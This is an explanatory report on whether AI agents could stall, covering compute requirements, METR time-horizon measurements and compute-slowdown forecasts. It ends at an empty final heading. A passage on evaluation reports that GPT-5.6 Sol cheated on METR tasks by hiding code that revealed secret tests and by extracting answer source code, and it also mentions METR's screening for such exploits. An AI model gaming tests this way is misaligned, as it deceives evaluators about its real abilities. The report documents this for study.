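# Could Agentic AI Stall? Compute Requirements and Technical Barriers

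## What agentic AI is and what a stall would mean

Agentic AI refers to computer systems, called agents, that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results, with little human direction. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives much the same definition, a system that can "plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals". Nearly every current agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. A chatbot built on such a model answers a question and stops, while an agent keeps working by searching, editing files, running programs and choosing each next step based on the last result.

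Agents have improved quickly for several years, and much of the improvement has come from using more computing power. Progress could stall if the computing power it requires becomes impossible to build, pay for or run, or if developers meet a technical obstacle that more computing power does not remove.

### How an agent works

A user might ask a coding agent to fix a calendar program that shows the wrong weekday after 29 February. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles such tasks. A conventional program, called the harness, assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the bug report. It sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool. The first request might be to search the project for the function that works out weekdays. The harness runs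 the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The model might then make three more requests, one at a time: to read a file, to change two lines of it and to run the project's tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt, and the model requests a different change. The loop ends when the model produces a message saying that the bug is fixed and the tests pass, instead of another request.

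The model only turns text into text, and the harness carries out the actions. Models handle text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. A model's context is the text it can take into account at once, including its own earlier steps, and every model has a limit. An agent that makes hundreds of tool requests can reach that limit. Codex then replaces the record of the work with a shorter version, which may leave out why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, introduced another arrangement, in which the model keeps notes and can search the older parts of the record.

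### Where the computing power goes

People in the field use "compute" to mean both computing work and the chips that do it. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used as a reference for capacity, can perform about 10^15 a second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single H100 more than 3,000 years, so developers use tens of thousands of chips at once.

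Training, the most familiar use of compute, has two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to make the right token more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Fixing a bug is a convenient task when the code has a set of tests, because the tests can grade the attempt.

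Experiments use another share of compute. Before a developer commits to a large training run, its researchers use smaller runs to test ideas such as a new model design, a different mix of data, or a different way of scoring. These experiments help the developer learn how to train the next model well, but they do not directly improve any product.

Inference, which means running a model after its training, also requires compute. Each pass through the agent's loop is an inference call, so an agent that tries fifty things before it succeeds uses far more compute than a chatbot that answers once. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study by the research group Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that a model will use roughly as much compute for inference over its lifetime as for training. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among all these uses, so serving more customers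 leaves fewer chips for testing ideas.

### Effective compute and the time horizon

Raw FLOP do not tell the whole story, because methods improve. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the group explains the usual way of allowing for this. Draw a curve of ability against training compute. A better method moves the curve to the left, so that the same ability needs less compute, and the size of the move is the gain in efficiency. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain:

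effective compute = A × C

where C is training compute in FLOP and A is the algorithmic multiplier.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods with an efficiency of A = 1. A year later, the developer uses four times the compute, and its new methods reach any given level of ability with a third of the FLOP, so A = 3. Effective compute is now 3 × 4 × 10^26, or 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which is twelve times the original. It would have tripled even without the extra compute.

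There is good evidence that A grows, but only poor evidence about how fast. OpenAI's small 2025 model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on a well-known multiple-choice exam than the company's 2020 model GPT-3, although the two used about the same training compute. Epoch AI estimates a gain of two to five times a year from comparisons like this. The Epoch AI author's best guess for training as a whole is about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. The name "algorithmic" is also a bit misleading, since better training data may account for most of the gain.

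A may depend on C, which is a more serious complication. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If the gains from many improvements also grow with scale, part of what looks like steady invention comes from ever larger training runs and would fade if the runs stopped growing.

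Effective compute measures what goes into a model, while the most widely used measure of what agents can do is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published by the research organisation METR in March 2025, proposed measuring the length of tasks agents could complete because they seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR records how long skilled professionals take on each task, then has the agent attempt the same tasks several times. It fits a curve to the results, with the agent's chance of success falling as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is shorter because agents succeed more often on shorter tasks.

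The figure refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than the people did. With a two-hour horizon, an agent's chance of success averages about half across two-hour tasks but can vary widely between them. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Horizons can be very different in other kinds of work. In January 2026, METR (2026) put those for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter.

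*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the time horizon Y as a function F of effective compute AC, or Y = F(AC). In the same model, A grows faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. A chip shortage would therefore slow progress immediately by shrinking training runs, and later by slowing the discovery of better methods.

### What could count as a stall

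A stall is a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in the improvement of the best agents' abilities, whatever the cause. People use the word for at least three disappointing situations that otherwise have little in common.

One kind of stall is a ceiling, where ability stops rising and more chips, data or money do not lift it. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes how this might happen. Some experts think that language models work mainly by memorising and by filling the gaps between what they have memorised, and that their vast knowledge hides weak reasoning. If so, progress beyond some level would need more flexible reasoning that learns from less data, and scale alone would not supply it at an affordable price. Other researchers dispute this, and some studies of models' inner workings have found that they form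 and use abstract concepts.

Evidence of a ceiling would be flat results on hard tasks at several developers even as their effective compute grew, say, tenfold. The tasks would need to be hard enough that better agents could still score higher. METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so flat results above that level would reflect the limits of the test rather than those of agents. Even a real ceiling may apply only to one way of building models, and a new method could raise it.

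An input slowdown is less dramatic. More effective compute still improves ability as much as before, but it arrives more slowly because chips, power, money or new ideas do. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) forecast a mild case. It argued that reinforcement learning had been growing from a small share of developers' compute, and that the pace would drop once the share became sizable. A developer can quickly multiply a small share by moving chips from other work, but once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute.

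In an input slowdown, gains would take longer to arrive, but ability plotted against effective compute would stay on the same curve. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from a ceiling because developers often do not publish the training compute of their models.

The remaining possibility is a deployment stall, in which agents keep improving in tests but cost too much or fail too often for people to use them. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes in them matter and are hard to spot. Whether an agent saves time also depends on how long its work takes to check. For example, an agent might do a person's eight-hour job correctly half the time. If checking the result takes one hour, delegating the job takes five hours of human time on average, because the person spends one hour checking and, in half the cases, eight hours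 redoing the work. If checking takes six hours, the average rises to ten, which is longer than doing the job without the agent. The agent would then need a success rate above 75% to save any time, and that leaves out the cost of running it and the mistakes the checker misses.

In a deployment stall, test scores would keep rising while paid use levelled off, and companies would still have people check every step. This could turn into an input slowdown, since investors will not keep paying for larger chip clusters if customers do not want what the clusters produce. A slowdown that governments or companies choose, by law or by agreement, is a separate case because it would not show what was technically or economically possible.

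### The two positions

Those who expect progress to continue point out that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and that ability has risen with it. Epoch AI examined investment, data, chips and energy in a 2025 study and found no single compelling reason for the growth to end before 2030. They also point to obstacles that AI has already overcome. The Epoch study named proving a substantial new theorem without help as a task on which AI had not yet improved much with scale. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on large gaps between prime numbers. If A grows severalfold a year, better methods can also make up for a good part of any chip shortage, and more still if AI does much of the research.

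People who expect a stall can accept all of this and still argue that such rapid growth will exhaust its supplies. By Epoch's own figures, the world's installed stock of leading AI chips grows only 2.3-fold a year, so training runs can grow faster than the stock only until they use most of it, and the chips for the largest models of 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Sceptics also doubt that skills learned on tasks with easily checked answers will carry over to tasks without them. Hobbs and colleagues report that the gains from training models to reason do seem to generalise less well than the gains from pre-training. An agent that loses track of a long project, or retains nothing from earlier work, may remain an assistant however well it does in tests.

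Much of the disagreement is about whether F keeps its shape as agents take on longer and messier work, and whether A can keep rising if the supply of compute stops growing.

### The position in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Agents built on such models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In July, the United Nations panel still listed reliability and complex, multi-step projects among the weak points. But what counts as a stall has changed. Hobbs and colleagues imagined a 2030 in which progress had slowed and AI systems did well-defined tasks that take people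 hours or days. Agents can already do such tasks in software.

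## How fast agents have been improving, and earlier predictions of a wall

In March 2023, the strongest language model available was OpenAI's GPT-4, and an agent built on it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person three or four minutes. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more. Most of the evidence on how fast agents have improved comes from METR's time horizons, which measure the pace of progress more reliably than the ability of any one model.

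### How METR arrives at a time horizon

A time horizon depends first on the people METR times. They have about five years of experience on average, and METR asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt does not dominate. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

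All these people start the task without knowing the project. An employee who already knew it would finish sooner, so what METR calls a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

The agent then makes six attempts at each task, within a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores the results. Some attempts earn a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. METR looks for these with keyword searches and language models, and several people review whatever looks suspicious. METR normally marks cheating as failure.

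The curve that METR fits to the results is a logistic function, which is S-shaped and can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The fitting program finds the h and b that best match the agent's successes and failures. Suppose it finds h = 2 hours and b = 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task, which makes its 80% horizon half an hour.

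To find the margin of error, METR repeats the whole calculation many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The 95% confidence interval is the range that contains 95% of the resulting estimates. If only a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, the estimates vary widely depending on which of those tasks each resample includes.

### The trend since 2019

When METR published the method in March 2025, the best agents almost always succeeded on tasks of under four minutes but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of more than about four hours. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR was unsure of the exact rate but fairly confident that it was between one and four doublings a year. Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, a forecast based on the trend would be off by only about two years, because a factor of ten is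 a little over three doublings.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The time horizon still doubled about every seven months over the whole period, but the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows three- to fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

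Part of that acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 had been 109 days. Switching to the new set cut the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 by more than half and raised GPT-5's from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although neither model had changed. Still, 109 days is far shorter than seven months, so only the size of the acceleration is in doubt.

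The table gives METR's estimates for the first five models, together with its later figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
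| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

A doubling may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on this scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which must have made progress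 look faster than it was. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about twelvefold in a year, doubling roughly every hundred days. The easier range cannot explain that growth, because all of it was beyond the 30-minute mark.

The pace has surprised people who follow these measurements closely. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

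### Why the measure is running out

The intervals in the table widen towards the bottom because METR has too few long tasks. In January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, the most that its tasks can reliably measure. Anthropic's own tests suggested a longer horizon. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

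Cheating made the next estimate less reliable. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's intermediate submissions on one task contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. On another task, the model extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that the lower figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Anyone who plotted that figure without knowing about the cheating might have seen the start of a plateau. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the model can do, because an attempt that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have finished the task honestly.

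In early September 2026, METR's page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and does not try to cover every release.

Smaller methodological choices also affect the horizons, though less than the shortage of long tasks does. METR estimates that treating no task as longer than eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), is more thorough and allows for uncertainty in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals,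 which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong.

METR replaced much of this in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations, which added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the older ones. An increase from one hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 is a little over five doublings in about 19 months, or one every three and a half months.

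Models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At the end of 2026, the horizon was still growing quickly on tasks with checkable answers, but there is no comparable trend for tasks that depend on judgement.

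### Coding projects that take people weeks

Existing software is one source of harder tasks. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, an agent must write a program that behaves identically to an existing one. The 25 programs to be reproduced include data tools, cryptography and software for biologists. The agent can run the original as often as it likes, read its documentation and see some of the tests, but it has no access to the source code or the internet, so it must work out the structure of the whole program for itself. To pass, its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden so that the agent cannot pass by storing the right answers.

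Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. Even the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so strictly speaking the task remains unsolved. On another task, an agent worked for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

When the benchmark came out in the summer of 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

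These results do not establish a time horizon of several weeks, because nobody timed an engineer on gotree and the estimate is rough, at 2 to 17 weeks. The programs are also public, so the models may have seen the code in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents failed on some programs they seemed to have memorised and succeeded on others they had not, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for their success. A more serious limitation is that agents could use the original program to settle any question about what the new one should do. Most software projects have no such reference, and finding out what the customer wants is a large part of the work. Still, MirrorCode shows that agents can keep a large project coherent for days when they can check their own progress, which a few years ago was a plausible place for them to hit a wall.

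### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a statistical model that gives each AI model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The index uses easy benchmarks to tell weak models apart and hard ones to tell strong models apart, and Epoch AI can add new benchmarks as models approach the top score on old ones.

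The best score on this index rose nearly twice as fast from 2024 on as it had before. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the newer pace at about 14 points a year. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had announced in September. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take more than four months. The scale assigns GPT-5 a score of 150, so the best score rose 24 points in the 15 months after that model's release, compared with the 17 or 18 expected from the trend.

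Both the index and the time horizon show that progress sped up in 2024, about when developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason. Progress had not slowed by November 2026, though some forecasters had expected it to once this training took up a sizable share of compute. METR estimated that month that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

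The agreement is weaker evidence because the two measures aren't independent. Both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, and developers can train agents on tasks of that kind. Points on the index also have no natural meaning, so a gain of 14 might make an agent useful for a whole new kind of work or change very little in practice.

### Three claims that AI was hitting a wall

The best-known early prediction of a wall came from the psychologist Gary Marcus in March 2022, in his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* for the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning is the use of large neural networks, which include language models. Marcus argued that making language models bigger improved their next-word predictions much more than their truthfulness or reasoning, and that the approach might already be nearing diminishing returns. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with symbolic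 methods, which are programs that follow explicit rules.

Marcus was right that invented facts would be a stubborn problem, and language models still produce them. He also has a fair point about symbols, since today's agents depend on conventional programs to run their tools and test their code, and much of their improvement since 2024 came from something other than a bigger pre-trained model. But he underestimated how much neural networks could still improve. GPT-4, a larger network of the same general kind as its predecessors, arrived a year later and reasoned far better than they did. Later gains in reasoning came from training the networks differently, without building explicit rules into them.

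The second claim came from inside the companies. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had been a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pre-training had levelled off.

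These reports were largely accurate. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, at a very high price, and withdrew it from its service for developers that July. But many readers mistook a problem with pre-training for a problem with AI. Two months before the reports, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its successor o3 reached a horizon of two hours in April 2025, compared with METR's estimate of about five minutes for GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024.

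The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 prompted the third round of predictions of a wall. OpenAI had built up expectations for years, but many users found the model only slightly better than what they already had. A fault on launch day made that impression worse by sending many questions to a weaker version. The New Yorker ran an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport titled "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?"

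The disappointed reviewers had some reason to be. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by then. After the release, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) concluded that several much larger training runs and a great deal of extra reinforcement learning had produced no very large jump. It nevertheless put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. GPT-5 matched that rate almost exactly, since its horizon was about 1.8 times that of o3, which was less than four months older. People had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 was such a leap over GPT-4, but o1 and o3 had already made much of that improvement. Within six months of GPT-5's release, the measured horizon had more than tripled.

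A more recent critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), accepts that agents are impressive and still improving, but argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks agents can handle. The three earlier failed predictions don't count against that argument.

### How much the failed predictions prove

The failure of the predictions of 2022, 2024 and 2025 rules out an early wall, but it is very weak evidence about whether agents will hit one later. If agents were going to stall in 2029, those predictions would have failed in the same way.

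Each year without a wall should lower the estimated chance of one, but only modestly. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the chance of a wall in any given year was either 5% or 25%, with both equally likely, for an average of 15%. The probability of four years without a wall is about 81% at the lower figure and 32% at the higher one. After four such years, this person should be about 72% confident in the lower figure, and their estimate for the coming year should fall from 15% to about 11%. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk is constant. If rapid growth uses up chips, power or money, the risk rises as growth continues, and the early years without a wall are even less reassuring.

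Computer processors provide a precedent. Their clock speeds rose for decades, and warnings that chips were about to reach their limits kept proving premature. But clock speeds leveled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers then put several processors on one chip, and total computing power kept rising, though programs that could not divide up their work gained much less.

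People who predicted a wall in 2024 had found a real problem with pre-training, but they underestimated how soon reinforcement learning would take over. Evidence that one method is reaching its limits should therefore count for little unless there are also reasons to think that nothing can replace it. However, reinforcement learning was already available in 2024 and used little compute at the time, and the next replacement may not have those advantages.

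The trend so far also can't show whether progress will stall. METR fitted several curves to the data up to March 2025 and found that exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line. It has seen no sign of the growth levelling off. But a curve that eventually flattens looks exponential in its early part, and when METR considered fitting such a curve, it found that tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

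## How slower compute growth would delay agents

The trend alone cannot show when it will end, but researchers can model what drives it and estimate the effect of one driver weakening. In November 2025, Parker Whitfill of MIT, independent researcher Ben Snodin and Joel Becker of METR did this for compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They concluded that if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon will also grow half as fast. This relies on two equations and several assumptions, some of which look weaker at the end of 2026 than they did a year earlier.

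### From compute to time horizon

The model starts from Y = F(AC), which links the time horizon Y to training compute C and the algorithmic multiplier A. A second equation describes how A improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, E is experiment compute, and β and λ are positive numbers. λ sets how much faster methods improve when more experiments are run. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the larger β is, the more experiments it takes to improve methods by a further 10%. The equation follows a 1995 model of research by the economist Charles Jones.

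Here, a growth rate is the number of doublings per year, so compute that quadruples every year has twice the growth rate of compute that doubles every year. The argument has four steps.

1. A and C are multiplied together, so their growth rates add up. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.
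2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If methods improve too quickly, A^β outruns E^λ and improvement slows down. If they improve too slowly, it speeds up. The growth rate of A therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. At the current pace of compute growth, half of any gap closes within months.
3. Suppose that a developer splits its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then both grow at the same rate as the total, g, and the time horizon grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
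4. From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant as well. If it stays constant, halving g halves the growth rate of the horizon.

A constant γ means that F is a power law, so every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, ten times the training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long if methods didn't change. Ten times the compute for both training and experiments would make it nearly eight times as long, once the experiments had led to better methods. On this account, about half of compute's effect on the time horizon, measured on a log scale, comes from better methods found through experiments.

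### A check on two families of models

When a developer trains models of different sizes with the same methods, A is fixed and only C varies. If F is a power law, plotting time horizon against training compute on log-log axes should give a straight line, with the same slope for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

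They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906), but the largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model with too little data for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error with an ideal balance of model size and data. This raised the R² to 0.949.

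Some of the bend remained, and a curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better than the straight line, with an R² of 0.972. On that curve, γ falls as compute grows, so every further gain needs more compute than the straight line implies. A compute slowdown would then delay week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

This is decent evidence about F over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although it comes from only two families, both much weaker than current agents. It is not evidence for the second equation, because the test holds methods fixed. The model gives an estimate of how fast methods improve, about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

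### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the FLOP a dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate. Under these plans, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. The 50% time horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. The 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than on the simple trend.

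Slower compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so when compute growth drops, it has more doublings left to reach the same task length.

For agents to progress from a 50% horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 hours, a working month, the horizon must grow by a factor of 10.4, or double about 3.4 times. At seven months per doubling, this takes 24 months. If the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the total rises to 47 months. The table also includes a milder slowdown and the faster doubling time that The Information reported in 2026.

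| Growth rate of compute | Time from 16 to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months at first | Doubling every 3.6 months at first |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 months | 12 months |
| One third lower | 36 months | 18 months |
| Halved | 47 months | 24 months |

All of these figures are for a slowdown that starts immediately. If it starts a year later, the 47 months fall to about 35. With the faster doubling time, agents would have nearly reached 167 hours by the time the slowdown began.

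The forecast of 2033 now looks too late. If the reports of a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 are right, a month-long horizon is only two doublings away, and agents would reach it before 2028 even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. A slowdown in 2028 would still delay longer tasks, such as projects that take people a year.

### Where the assumptions are weakest

The model uses a constant growth rate for the time horizon, but the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to three or four. For compute alone to explain this, it would have had to go from growing about fourfold a year to sixteenfold. No published figures suggest growth near that rate. Something else must have sped up the trend, and the shift of compute into reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. Slower compute growth may still slow the trend proportionally, but from a faster starting rate, and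 the old ratio between compute and horizon is no longer a good basis for predicting dates.

That ratio also comes from OpenAI alone. Whitfill and colleagues chose the company because it had the most data, and pieced together its compute from tax filings and estimates by Epoch AI. To convert dollars into FLOP, they had to make some guesses about which chips it had used, how fully and at what price. Any two quantities that grow steadily for six years will also look proportional to each other. Staff numbers or spending on data might have fitted the horizon about as well, so the claim that compute causes the horizon's growth has to come from the equations.

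The second equation is more doubtful than the first because it makes experiment compute the only input to better methods. When the researchers added human labour, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth lowered horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, a small difference. But they counted only people, and the model explicitly excludes a future in which AI labour replaces compute as the main source of progress. The evidence on how much methods depend on compute is also mixed. There are signs that some improvements help only at large scale, but Hobbs and colleagues cite an analysis by Barnett, which found that limits on compute were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

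If Barnett is right that methods will keep improving at full speed regardless of compute growth, then with the same values of γ and λ/β, halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by only about a quarter. Going from 16 to 167 hours would take 32 months instead of 47. Compute would still matter substantially because training runs use it directly.

### The projection and actual spending

So far, spending has grown about as fast as ever. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. This is consistent with the 2025 projection, in which growth doesn't slow until about 2028. But total spending is a poor measure of research compute because it also covers serving customers. A company whose total spending triples could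 be giving its researchers twice as much compute or four times as much.

More recent plans suggest the slowdown could come sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI will spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company projects $121 billion by 2028. If that figure is for 2028 alone and covers the same costs, spending will grow just under 1.6-fold a year from 2026 to 2028. Hobbs and colleagues put the improvement in computing per dollar at about 30% a year. The annual growth in OpenAI's compute would then fall by about half, from 3.9-fold to twofold.

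The slowdown would be less severe if OpenAI's compute could grow only as fast as the supply of new chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dropping to that pace would cut the growth rate of OpenAI's compute by about a third, as in the middle row of the table. Compute plans change quickly, though, and OpenAI might raise its own again if customers keep paying.

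### What forecasters expect

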